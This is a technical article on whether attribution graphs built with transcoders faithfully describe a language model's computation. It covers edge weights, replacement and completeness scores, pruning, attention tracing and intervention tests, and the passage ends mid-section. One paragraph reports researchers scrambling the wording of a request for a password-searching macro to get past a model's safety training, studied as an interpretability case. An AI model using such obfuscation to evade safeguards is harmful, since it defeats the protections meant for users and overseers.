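# Testing whether attribution graphs are faithful to a language model and consistent across prompts

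## What an attribution graph claims, and what would make it right

An attribution graph is a diagram of the internal steps by which a language model appears to have produced one output on one prompt. Its nodes stand for pieces of the prompt, concepts active inside the model, and candidate next words. Each arrow has a number showing how strongly one node raised or lowered another's value. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained neural networks. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, introduced the technique in its present form, and *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) made it available as an open-source library.

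Producing an attribution graph for the open Qwen-3 models now takes from a few seconds to a minute or two, according to *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026). Judging a graph is harder, because the method traces a more readable stand-in for parts of the model rather than the model itself. A detailed, plausible graph can therefore still misdescribe what the model did.

### The model, its neurons and its features

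A transformer, the design behind today's language models, cuts text into tokens (words or parts of words) and keeps one running vector for each token, the residual stream. Each layer adds to that vector twice. First its attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens. Then its MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a block of neurons that handles one token position at a time, adds a result of its own. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the two steps as

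x_mid = x_pre + Σ attn(x_pre)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

where the sum runs over the attention heads. Layers only ever add, so the vector at any depth is the sum of everything that earlier components wrote into it. At the end the model converts the last token's vector into a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

Most neurons in a language model are polysemantic, meaning that each fires on many unrelated things, probably because the model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons. This makes neurons poor nodes for a diagram of the model's computation. Researchers therefore train an auxiliary network that has far more units than the original vector has dimensions and keeps most of them at zero on any given input. These units are called features. Each is active on few inputs and ideally stands for one recognisable concept or function, and researchers label it by looking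 at the texts on which it fires most strongly.

The best-known auxiliary network, the sparse autoencoder, rebuilds a vector of activations out of features. That is awkward for tracing steps. Between a feature before an MLP and a feature after it lie a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so the strength of the link between the two features changes from input to input. Dunefsky and colleagues got round this with the transcoder, a sparse network that predicts the MLP's output from the MLP's input:

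z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

Each feature has an encoder vector (a row of W_enc), which determines how strongly it fires, and a decoder vector (a column of W_dec), which it writes to the output in proportion to its activation z. Training minimises

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalises a wrong output, the second penalises activity, and λ sets the trade-off between them. Neither term measures how the MLP computes its output.

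This version is a per-layer transcoder (PLT): its features write only to the output of their own layer. Ameisen and colleagues mainly use a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose features read the residual stream at one layer and may write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The reconstruction of layer ℓ's MLP output is then a sum over all layers up to ℓ,

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W_dec(ℓ′→ℓ) a(ℓ′), for ℓ′ ≤ ℓ

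where a(ℓ′) holds the activations of the features at layer ℓ′. CLTs cost more to train and give shorter, simpler graphs.

Whether features beat neurons is less settled than it was in 2025. In Ameisen and colleagues' tests, both kinds of transcoder clearly outperformed neurons with the weak activations zeroed out. But *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured neurons before the MLP's final projection, used a better attribution method, and found circuits as small as those built from sparse autoencoders. About 200 neurons accounted almost fully for Llama 3.1 8B's choice between singular and plural verbs. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) checked the local derivatives of six transcoders trained on Gemma 3 models against those of the corresponding MLPs. In the late layers, features that amount to single neurons accounted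 for almost all of the agreement. The features in an attribution graph may therefore not be the components the model itself uses.

### The local replacement model

Swapping every MLP for its transcoder yields the replacement model. It is a rough copy. Errors compound from layer to layer, and with the largest CLT that Ameisen and colleagues trained for an 18-layer research model, the top next token agreed with the original's on only half of the test prompts. (They left out easy prompts, keeping those the model got right with less than 80% confidence.)

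To study a single prompt, they build a local replacement model, which matches the original model more closely. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns (how much each token draws on each earlier one) and the denominators it uses to normalise its vectors. They hold both constant and replace the MLPs with transcoders. At each layer and token position, they then subtract the transcoder's output from the true MLP output and add the difference back in as a fixed vector. Each difference appears in the graph as an error node, which has outgoing edges but no incoming ones.

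The local replacement model now matches the original exactly, in every activation and every logit. The construction guarantees this match for any transcoder, so the match is no evidence that the transcoder is good. If a transcoder output only zeros, its error nodes would hold the entire output of every MLP, and the match would still be perfect even though the graph would contain no features.

Ameisen and colleagues compare the situation to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and drifts away from it elsewhere. To test whether two systems that agree at one point work the same way, one has to change something inside both and compare the effects. A note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread gives some reason for optimism, which is that each transcoder has to predict the model's true activations after a single step. This limits how much its mechanism can differ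 from the model's, just as two sorting programs whose memory had to match after every operation would probably be the same program. However, the note also finds that one can construct cases in which transcoders diverge from the model's mechanism.

### What an edge weight means

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model, using a CLT with 30 million features. The example from here on is one of the paper's prompts, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might get there in two steps, as a person would, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or it might have memorised the answer from similar sentences.

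Take a feature that fires on Texas as the target t, and a feature that fires on Dallas as the source s. The weight of the edge between them is

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

Here a_s is the activation of the Dallas feature on this prompt, and w(s→t) is how much the input to the Texas feature rises per unit of that activation. Computing w means carrying the source's decoder vectors along every path through the frozen attention heads and the residual stream, then taking the dot product of the result with the target's encoder vector. When both features are at the same token and no attention head intervenes, w is, ignoring normalisation, a product of decoder and encoder vectors that is the same on every prompt. Dunefsky and colleagues wanted transcoders to have this property.

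Add up all the edges coming into the Texas feature and the total is its pre-activation, the value before its threshold applies:

h_t = Σ A(s→t), summed over all sources s

This follows from the additive residual stream. The vector that the Texas feature reads is a sum of token embeddings, feature outputs, errors and what attention moved in from other positions. With attention patterns and denominators held constant, every contribution passes through linear operations only, and a dot product with a sum is the sum of the dot products. So the pre-activation splits into one number per source, plus a constant if the transcoder has bias terms. (The formula printed in *Circuit Tracing* has w where it should have A; *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) states the rule correctly.) The only nonlinearity left is the threshold. The feature outputs h_t if h_t is above the threshold and zero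 otherwise.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the Dallas feature has activation 4 and w = 0.5, which gives an edge of 2.0. A feature for the word "state" contributes 0.6, an error node 0.7, and a competing feature −0.3, so the pre-activation is 3.0. If the threshold is 1.5, the Texas feature fires. Without Dallas, the total drops to 1.0 and the Texas feature does not fire. This follows from arithmetic in the stand-in, but it is only a prediction about Claude 3.5 Haiku, and almost a quarter of the pre-activation comes from an error node that nobody can interpret.

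Some influences have no edge in the graph. Attention patterns are treated as constants, so the graph can show that information about Dallas reached the last token but not why the model moved it there. The graph also omits features that other features suppressed to zero, even when the answer depended on their being inactive.

### Five claims in one diagram

A raw graph has on the order of a hundred active features per token and can have millions of edges. Pruning removes the nodes and edges with the least influence on the output. Influence is the summed strength of all paths from one node to another, computed from absolute edge weights scaled so that each node's inputs add up to one. The researcher then groups features with similar roles into supernodes by hand. These steps reduced the Dallas graph to a small diagram in which "Dallas" leads to "Texas", "capital" leads to "say a capital", and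 both "Texas" and "say a capital" lead to "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues concluded that two-step reasoning coexists with a shortcut to the answer. They also warn that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, including this one.

It is easy to look at such a diagram and believe five different things at once.

| Claim | On the Dallas prompt | What would test it |
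|---|---|---|
| This feature matters | The Texas features help to produce "Austin" | Ablate them (remove their contribution) in the original model and measure the change in the output |
| This feature drives that one | The Dallas features switch on the Texas features | Ablate or steer (scale up or add) the Dallas features in the original model and measure the Texas features |
| This chain produces the output | The answer travels from Dallas through Texas to Austin | Change Dallas while holding Texas fixed; change Texas alone; see which of the two the answer follows |
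| Nothing else important is involved | No other route contributes much | Measure the influence that errors and pruned nodes carry; ablate everything outside the graph; search for rival routes |
| The same happens on other prompts | Oakland leads to California and then to Sacramento | Repeat the graphs and the interventions over a prompt family, a set of prompts built so that the mechanism should, or should not, be at work |

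Lindsey and colleagues intervened on the Dallas prompt in several of these ways, and the results mostly supported the graph. But evidence for one row does not establish the next, because each link in a chain can be real without the chain producing the answer. Dallas might activate Texas, and Texas might promote Austin when a researcher turns it up, while most of the effect on the answer to this prompt comes through the shortcut. Lindsey and colleagues caution that multi-step effects in a graph may not exist in the underlying model.

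The opposite mistake is to reject the Texas route because the model still answers "Austin" after Texas is ablated. The route may be real, since the shortcut may produce the answer without it. Ameisen and colleagues often find several mechanisms contributing to one answer in parallel, so they don't make necessity their standard.

The fourth claim is the hardest to support, and people rarely state it. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) point out that researchers who infer a circuit from an intervention assume that the chosen components cover all the causal pathways and that the intervention does not activate a parallel circuit that was previously inactive. A large effect supports neither assumption. Lin and Liu looked for a section stating such assumptions in ten interpretability papers, including the transcoder paper by Dunefsky and colleagues, and then in a wider set of thirty, and found none.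 This count is weak evidence about the field because they chose the ten by hand and had the thirty coded from titles and abstracts, but their conceptual point does not depend on it.

As for the fifth claim, a graph describes only one prompt, since its attention patterns and error nodes are specific to that prompt. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort evidence by the three rungs of computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder: what correlates with what, what changes under intervention, and what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. They argue that ablating a circuit shows that behaviour changes on the tested prompts, but not that the circuit is the only part of the model that produces the behaviour, or that the finding extends to new inputs. They also consider evidence on the third rung largely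 unobtainable. That seems too pessimistic for a single ablation on a single prompt, because anyone who has the weights can rerun the prompt with the ablation in place. But the rerun cannot show whether the ablated vectors also represent "Texas" on other prompts.

### Four ways for a graph to be good

Ameisen and colleagues assess their graphs for sufficiency, mechanistic faithfulness and interpretability, and mention coherence in passing. The four come apart easily.

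Sufficiency is the extent to which the nodes in the graph account for the output. It concerns the fourth claim, and the replacement and completeness scores measure it. A graph with few error nodes can score well and still have the steps wrong. Mechanistic faithfulness is the degree to which the graph's steps are the ones the original model takes. The test is to perturb both the replacement model and the original and compare their responses. A faithful graph may still be insufficient. For example, the model may really take the path through Texas that the graph shows, but also use the shortcut, which the graph leaves out.

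An attribution graph is interpretable if a person can tell what its features mean and follow the paths between them. This standard is the most likely to mislead, because a graph that resembles human reasoning is persuasive whether or not the model reasons that way. A single graph is coherent if its labels and groupings fit together and predict correctly. For example, a "Texas" supernode should not contain features for Southern food. Ameisen and colleagues did not measure this and left readers to check the groupings themselves. Graphs are coherent across prompts if the same explanation recurs wherever the same mechanism should be at work.

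The vocabulary is a trap for anyone who reads further. In older work on circuits, "faithfulness" without the adjective is something else. Arora and colleagues define it as

faithfulness(C) = E[m(C) − m(∅)] / E[m(M) − m(∅)]

where m is a measure of the behaviour, such as the gap between two logits, M is the intact model, C is the model with everything outside the circuit set to its average value, and ∅ is the model with every node ablated. A value of 1 means that the circuit alone preserves the behaviour, which is closer to sufficiency. Their "completeness" uses the same fraction with the circuit itself ablated, and the ideal value is 0. The completeness score of an attribution graph is a different quantity again, and there higher is better.

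### Influence is not function

Even an attribution graph that met all four standards would not be an algorithm. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes attribution graphs from computational graphs. A computational graph specifies the function that computes each node's value from its inputs, so you can compute the output from the graph alone. An attribution graph records only how strongly each node influenced the next, so computing the output also requires the original model. Bushnaq and colleagues propose a rival to transcoders that splits up a model's parameters, but they make the same criticism of their own graphs, which come from a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. They note that others have used CLT graphs in a similar way.

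The edges don't show whether a feature needs all of its inputs. Suppose a Texas feature has an edge of 2.0 from "Dallas" and one of 0.6 from "state". The feature might need both words, or "Dallas" might be enough to activate it. With a transcoder, one can find out which is true in the replacement model by looking up the feature's threshold, but the answer holds only while attention and errors stay frozen and no inactive feature becomes active.

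Bushnaq and colleagues add that attributions can be wrong even about the size of an influence. When an attention head is already almost entirely fixed on one token, small changes barely shift its attention, so a gradient taken through it understates the effect of removing the upstream node. A transcoder graph with frozen attention omits that influence entirely. The Dallas graph therefore can't be used to determine what the model would write if the prompt asked for the state's largest city, which requires running the model again.

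## Measuring what the graph captures and what it leaves out

It makes sense to measure how much of the model's computation a graph captures before testing whether its steps are correct. This check takes the least compute, because it needs only the edge weights and no further runs of the model. It produces two numbers, the replacement score and the completeness score. Both are useful, but a graph can score well on both and still miss the step that a researcher wants explained.

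### From edge weights to influence

Ameisen and colleagues first put the edge weights in a matrix with one row for each target node and one column for each source node. They take absolute values and divide each row by its sum to get a matrix A, in which each node's inputs add up to one. In the earlier example, the Texas feature had invented inputs of 2.0 from "Dallas", 0.6 from "state", 0.7 from an error node and −0.3 from a competing feature. Their absolute values add up to 3.6, so the nonzero entries in the feature's row of A are 0.56, 0.17, 0.19 and 0.08. The rows for prompt tokens and error nodes are all zeros because nothing feeds into them.

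An entry of A covers a single step. The entries of A² cover all two-step paths, where the strength of a path is the product of the shares along it, and A³ covers the three-step paths. Adding up all the powers gives the influence matrix:

B = A + A² + A³ + ⋯ = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

The series stops by itself, because edges only run forward through the model and no path can go on for ever. The entry B(t, s) is the influence of node s on node t. If the graph has several candidate output tokens, the researcher averages their rows of B, weighting each by the probability that the model gave to that token. (The pseudocode in *Circuit Tracing* multiplies B by these weights on the wrong side, which would make every influence zero.)

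A node's influence on the output is the probability that a random walk backwards through the graph passes through it. The walk starts at the output and at each step moves to one of the current node's inputs, choosing each input with a probability equal to its share. It stops when it reaches a prompt token or an error node.

Taking absolute values hides cancellation. If a feature receives +5 from one source and −5 from another, the two cancel in the model, but both sources still get a large influence. Influence is therefore a way to rank nodes, not a measure of how much removing one would change the output. Measuring that requires an intervention.

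### The two scores

The replacement score is the share of the output's influence that comes from prompt tokens along paths free of error nodes:

replacement = Σ B(output, e), summed over all token nodes e

In terms of the walk, it is the probability of ending at a token rather than at an error.

The completeness score looks at one node at a time. Let f(v) be the share of node v's inputs that come from anything other than an error node. Completeness is the average of f(v), weighted by influence:

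completeness = Σ B(output, v) f(v) / Σ B(output, v)

Both sums run over the features and the output node, which has a weight of one. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the full definitions.

Suppose the output takes 0.6 of its input from feature F, 0.3 from feature G and 0.1 from an error node. F takes half of its input from tokens and half from errors, while G takes all of its input from tokens. Then

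replacement = 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.60

completeness = (1 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1) / (1 + 0.6 + 0.3) = 1.5 / 1.9 ≈ 0.79

The gap between 0.60 and 0.79 is normal. Completeness gives partial credit to a node that features mostly explain, whereas a single error node anywhere on a path disqualifies the whole path from the replacement score. The definitions also tie the two scores together:

completeness = 1 − (1 − replacement) / N

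where N is the average number of steps in the backward walk, 1.9 in this example. If two graphs have the same replacement score, the one with longer paths will have the higher completeness, although just as much of its influence starts at error nodes. Someone who quotes only the completeness score is quoting the flattering one.

These scores depend on the quality of the transcoder, unlike the exact match between the local replacement model and the original. If the transcoder output only zeros, both scores would fall to the share of the output that comes straight from the tokens through attention, which would probably be small.

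### What graphs have scored so far

A stricter test, mentioned earlier, is to run the full replacement model without error nodes to correct it. With the largest CLT that Ameisen and colleagues trained for their 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original model's about 50% of the time. The graph scores are more lenient because the error nodes keep every activation at its true value, and the scores only measure how much those nodes contribute.

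For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which Ameisen and colleagues' 18-layer model completes with "telephone", a CLT graph scored 0.61 on replacement and 0.80 on completeness. A PLT graph of the same prompt scored 0.37 and 0.78. The CLT graph accounts for each node's input only slightly better, but its replacement score is much higher, mostly because its paths are shorter. If 22% of the input is error at every step, a path that takes four steps to get back to the prompt has a 0.78⁴ = 0.37 chance of avoiding error nodes. With 20% error and two steps, the chance is 0.80² = 0.64. These step counts are consistent with the average path lengths measured on a different prompt, which were 3.7 for the PLT graph and 2.3 for the CLT graph. No score computed from the graph can show whether the original model also takes so few steps.

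Newer scores come from open models. In *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and co-authors from five organisations replicated the method on small models, including GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. In *CLT-Forge* (2026), Draye, Palit and colleagues released a library for training CLTs and tested it on the same two models. Zhuo and colleagues (November 2026) compared four ways of training a CLT on the 36-layer Qwen3-8B-Base.

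| Source | Model | Stand-in | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | 18-layer research model, one prompt | CLT | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Ameisen and colleagues | same model and prompt | PLT | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath | GPT-2 | PLT with a skip connection | 0.72 | – |
| Draye and colleagues | GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B | CLT | about 0.8 | about 0.95 |
| Zhuo and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base, 100 prompts | four CLTs | 0.58–0.62 | 0.89–0.90 |

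These rows can't be fairly ranked against one another because the models differ in size and the prompts differ in difficulty. For example, Zhuo and colleagues kept a prompt only if the model predicted the next token correctly, the token was rare and had not appeared earlier in the prompt, and the prediction was not too easy.

The replacement score also depends on how many features are active per token. Of the four CLTs that Zhuo and colleagues trained, the one with the worst reconstruction left 32% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained, against 27–29% for the others, yet it had the second-best replacement score. They attribute this to its 452 active features per token, compared with 360 or fewer for the others, which gave influence more routes that avoid error nodes. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* points out the extreme case, a graph that includes every neuron of every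 MLP, which has a replacement score of 1.0 because it simplifies nothing and so has no errors. A replacement score therefore means little without the number of active features per token.

### A closer output can come with a lower score

Bringing a replacement model's output closer to the original's doesn't always give graphs with fewer errors. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath report that their team took transcoders already trained on GPT-2 and fine-tuned them end to end, putting them all into the model at once and training them to bring its predictions closer to the original's, while still penalising bad reconstructions. The KL divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of predictions are and is zero when they are identical, fell from 0.33 to 0.20. The unexplained variance hardly changed, but the replacement score got worse, falling from 0.723 to 0.705.

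The drop is small, and the team suspected that weighting the two goals differently might have avoided it. Still, it makes sense that the two measures can diverge. End-to-end training teaches transcoders to produce the right prediction, which later transcoders can do by compensating for the mistakes of earlier ones. Such compensation doesn't raise the replacement score, because the local replacement model has already corrected the mistakes at every layer.

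*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* kept only the most active neurons of Gemma 3 4B and added a trained linear correction to each layer's output. This gave a lower KL divergence than transcoders did, but much worse reconstruction. Graphs built from neurons also had lower replacement scores than graphs built from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope transcoders, at the usual 10 to 100 active units per token. The paper concludes that some of what transcoders learn improves reconstruction but doesn't matter to the model's behaviour. If so, part of a transcoder's replacement score can come from accounting for activity that has little effect on the answer.

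Lower reconstruction error does not guarantee a higher replacement score. A skip transcoder has a linear connection from its input directly to its output, which lowers its reconstruction error. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath's team found that it also tends to lower the replacement score for a given reconstruction error, probably because the connection passes on the errors of earlier layers. Draye and colleagues tried training on the replacement score directly and got unstable, noisy results.

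The replacement score is therefore a reasonable way to compare two transcoders for the same model if they are tested on the same prompts and have similar numbers of active features. It is, however, a poor measure of how well anyone understands the model.

### What pruning costs

Nobody reads a raw graph. Ameisen and colleagues prune theirs in two passes:

1. Compute every node's influence on the output, sort the nodes, and keep the most influential ones until they account for 80% of the total.
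2. Recompute influence in the smaller graph. Score each remaining edge by its share of the target's input multiplied by the target's influence, and keep the top edges until they account for 98% of the total.

Pruning typically leaves about one in ten nodes and one in 500 edges. Both thresholds were chosen by hand, as a compromise between keeping the important paths and producing a graph a person can work with.

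A pruned graph needs new scores that count the discarded features as error. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe adding each discarded feature's output to the error node at the same layer and token, then taking absolute values and normalising as before. Because the addition comes first, contributions with opposite signs can cancel within an error node, which makes the pruned graph look slightly better.

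Ameisen and colleagues show the trade-off on a prompt that asks for an acronym, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG":

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

A graph pruned to 27 nodes is small enough for a person to take in at one sitting, but 42% of the input to the average important node then comes from errors or removed features.

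The diagrams that appear in papers are smaller still, since researchers pick out a few groups of features by hand. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't score these diagrams, which leave out necessary but dull parts, such as the features in an addition prompt that represent "this is a math problem". But Neuronpedia, a website where people build and share attribution graphs, scores hand-picked subgraphs. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), only the features that the user has put into groups count as explained. A replacement score of 0.8 may therefore describe the raw graph, the pruned graph or the hand-picked diagram. A high score for the raw graph is weak support for a small diagram drawn from it.

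Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath's team advises people who train their own transcoders to let five to ten times as many features be active as the final graph should contain, and then to prune the excess. For a given final graph size, this gave better replacement scores than very sparse transcoders or very heavy pruning.

### Where the errors are

Completeness is an average, so it can be high even when an important node gets much of its input from errors. In the small example above, completeness was 0.79, but half of F's input came from errors. For a claim that certain words in the prompt switch on F, the relevant number is 0.5.

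Errors also vary by layer. In one of Zhuo and colleagues' CLTs, which had the same number of active features in every layer, the unexplained variance was about 5–12% in the first few layers, over 40% in layers 15 to 19, and under 4% in the last. Ameisen and colleagues found that features near the input tend to represent particular words and features near the output tend to represent the next word, while more abstract features are common in the middle. The CLT therefore leaves the most variance unexplained around the layers where a researcher would look for reasoning.

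Attribution graphs capture less of a model's computation when the text is unusual. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for a macro that searches for passwords, with the words scrambled and the capitals mixed up to get past its safety training. The model refused. The graph contained features related to refusal near the end of the prompt, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers could not trace how the model had recognised the request as harmful. Poor reconstruction is expected here because such text is rare in the transcoder's training data. This is unfortunate because odd inputs that provoke surprising behaviour are often the ones people most want to explain.

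The remedy is to examine the error nodes individually. Researchers can sort them by influence, note each one's layer and token, and then compute f(v) for every feature in the proposed explanation. Errors on a comma may be harmless, but if errors feed the explanation's central feature, part of the explanation is missing.

### Attention: the graph shows what moved but not why

The second gap comes from freezing the attention patterns, and it leaves no trace in either score.

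Ameisen and colleagues show what an attribution graph can leave out with the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph has strong edges from "Sally" features on the earlier word to the output "Sally". Language models are known to have induction heads, attention heads that look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy whatever came after it. The edges are accurate but unhelpful, because they don't show how the model found the right word to copy.

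Their other example is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The model answers B. In the graph, the answer comes from features that fire on the letter B in the list of options. The graph doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year.

Copying a word takes only a few short steps, so neither graph needs many error nodes, and a graph like this can have high replacement and completeness scores. The published averages don't reflect the problem either, because Zhuo and colleagues followed Ameisen and colleagues in excluding prompts whose answer had already appeared in the text, which removes cases like "Aunt Sally".

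### Tracing attention

In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, described a way to fill this gap. It rests on the formula for an attention score. When a head at one position (the query) decides how much to draw on an earlier position (the key), it computes

score = x_qᵀ W x_k

where x_q and x_k are the residual stream vectors at the two positions and W is a fixed matrix that belongs to the head. If a sparse autoencoder has written each vector as a sum of features, plus a bias and an error, the product can be multiplied out:

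score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ (vᵢᵀ W vⱼ) + terms that involve a bias or an error

Here aᵢ and vᵢ are the activation and direction of a feature at the query position, and aⱼ and vⱼ are those of a feature at the key position. Each term is the contribution of one pair of features. With a hundred active features at each position, one head has ten thousand feature pairs for each pair of words, so researchers sort the terms and read the largest.

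That explains the attention of one head. The researcher still has to know which heads matter for a given edge. A path through several layers can pass through a different head at each one, so the number of possible routes grows exponentially with the distance. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers. Each head's contribution to an edge, which they call its head loading, is then easy to compute:

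loading of head h = a_s a_t (v_tᵀ O_h V_h v_s) · attention_h(p_s, p_t)

The matrices V_h and O_h determine what the head reads from the source and writes to the target, and the last factor is how strongly the target's position attends to the source's. However, without transcoders, the steps through the MLPs are no longer linear, and the attributions may hold only for the prompt they were computed on.

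On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the important heads combined two searches, one for any name and one for the names of aunts and uncles. Heads earlier in the model had already marked "Sally" as an aunt's name by matching first names with the titles before them. Kamath and colleagues then suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features on "Sally", but only where the selected heads used them to decide where to attend. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and gave generic aunts' names instead. To get this effect, they had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of all heads. They suspect that when one head stops attending, later heads take over.

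On the multiple-choice prompt, the heads favoured positions with "correct answer" features, especially when the context called for picking an option. When the researchers suppressed these features on 1945 and added them to another option, the model's answer shifted toward that option. They traced the "correct answer" features back to features for 1945 and for the end of the war, but error nodes hid the rest.

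Kamath and colleagues' most surprising case is a yes-or-no question about whether a banana is yellow. They found no clear evidence that the model recalls the colour of bananas and compares it with the colour in the question, as one might expect. In the "yellow" and "red" versions, the features that led to "Yes" and "No" both drew on fairly similar features at the word "banana". The main difference was in the heads that carried the information. One set of heads attended to "banana" when the colour matched, and another set did so when it clashed. In the "yellow" version, suppressing a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one in the input to these heads flipped the answer from yes to no. An ordinary attribution graph would not have shown this mechanism, because it adds up the contributions of all heads into one number per edge.

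Attention tracing has its own limits. A head's attention across all positions must add up to one, so a word may get high attention because the other words scored low. The method can't automatically find the features that lowered those scores. It also left out word order in these examples, although order presumably matters when a text mentions two aunts.

In related work on open models, *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) finds small sets of directions on the query and key sides of attention heads in Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen 3-4B Instruct, and splits attention scores among them. But this isn't yet a standard part of building a graph. Draye and colleagues still freeze attention patterns in their library and list attention tracing as a next step. It is safest to assume that a graph leaves attention unexplained unless its documentation indicates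 otherwise.

### Features that are missing because they are off

Sometimes a model gives an answer because certain features are inactive. Ameisen and colleagues describe a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku in which features for well-known people suppress "can't answer" features. The model answers a question about Michael Jordan but declines the same question about "Michael Batkin", a made-up name, because the "can't answer" features stay active.

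The graph for the Jordan question leaves out the "can't answer" features because they are inactive. This doesn't lower its scores, because an edge's weight is proportional to its source's activation. An inactive feature therefore has no influence, and a graph can reach a perfect score without it.

The standard remedy is to build graphs for a pair of prompts, here the Jordan and Batkin questions, and add to both graphs every feature that is active in at least one. This works because the edges into an inactive feature still exist and still add up to its pre-activation. In an example with invented numbers, a "can't answer" feature has a threshold of 1. On the Jordan prompt, it receives 3 from features for the form of the question and −4 from features for famous athletes, so its total is −1 and it stays off. On the Batkin prompt, the −4 is absent, so the total is 3 and the feature fires. The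 amended Jordan graph contains the −4 edge, which explains why the model didn't decline.

The choice of pair determines which features the comparison reveals. Comparing Jordan with Batkin reveals the "can't answer" features, whereas comparing him with a tennis player would mostly reveal features for tennis. So the researcher needs some idea of the alternative before starting, and loses one of the main attractions of attribution graphs, their ability to reveal mechanisms nobody thought to look for. Checking every inactive feature isn't practical when there are tens of millions of them. Ameisen and colleagues suggest looking for features that would become active after a single ablation, but they haven't tested this.

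### When to set a graph aside

There is no accepted score below which a graph is worthless. Ameisen and colleagues use the scores to compare transcoders and to flag prompts where their method does badly. To judge a particular graph, it is better to start with the claim someone wants to make and check the steps that claim depends on.

A researcher might claim that "Dallas" activates Texas features, which then promote "Austin". If most of the input to the Texas features comes from error nodes, the graph can't support the first half of this claim, though it may still support the second. The researcher can try a larger transcoder, or a more ordinary wording of the prompt if the behaviour survives the change. If errors still dominate that step, the graph is the wrong tool for the question. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath report that in many cases error nodes are so common that researchers can't trace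 the important circuits.

A graph may be missing important attention computation if its main path runs from a word in the prompt to the same word in the output. If 1945 were moved from option B to option C and the model answered C, the new graph would presumably trace the answer to the letter C, just as the old one traced it to the letter B. A researcher with both graphs would still not know how the model recognises the right year. To study a question like that, the researcher has to either trace the attention heads or drop the graph, however high its scores are.

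## Testing the graph's predictions by intervening on the model

The replacement and completeness scores come from the stand-in, so they can't show whether the original model takes the steps in the graph. To find that out, a researcher has to intervene on the original model and check whether the effects match the graph's predictions. A single intervention takes little more compute than an extra run of the model. It is harder to design a test that would fail if the graph were wrong, because some of the most natural tests would succeed anyway.

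### The procedure

Ameisen and colleagues intervene on a feature by multiplying its activation by a factor M and adjusting what it writes into the model. If the feature has activation a on the prompt and decoder vector d, the adjustment is

change = (M − 1) · a · d

A factor of 0 is an ablation, and any other factor is steering. A factor above 1 amplifies the feature, and a factor of −1 reverses the sign of its normal output. Since the change is proportional to M − 1, a factor of −1 produces twice as large a change as an ablation, and a factor of −5 produces a change six times as large.

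A full test has six steps:

1. Write the prediction down. It should list which features will rise or fall, what will happen to the output, and which features will stay as they are.
2. Choose the feature or supernode. One feature is often only a small part of a group with the same role, so researchers usually change the whole group.
3. Choose between ablation and steering, and set the strength.
4. Choose the range of layers in which to make the change.
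5. Run the original model on the same prompt with the change in place.
6. Measure the downstream features, by running the transcoder's encoders on the altered activations, and the probabilities of the next token.

People tend to skip the last part of step 1, but it helps distinguish between explanations that predict the same change in output. Ameisen and colleagues' 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". In the graph, one path runs from "plays" and "sport" to features that promote sports in general, and a separate path runs from "Michael Jordan" to basketball features. If the paths are parallel, suppressing one should make "basketball" less likely but leave the other path mostly unchanged. The researchers found both effects. The change in output alone would have fitted a single chain from one group of features to the other equally well.

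Steps 5 and 6 take a few lines of code in the circuit-tracer library by Hanna and colleagues. The user gives each feature's layer, token position and index, along with its new value, and the library returns the new output scores and feature activations. The choices in steps 3 and 4 affect the result more than they seem to.

### Why the layer range matters

An intervention on a per-layer transcoder feature changes the model in only one place, but a cross-layer feature may write to a dozen layers. Adding the change at each of them while the model runs can count the feature's effect twice.

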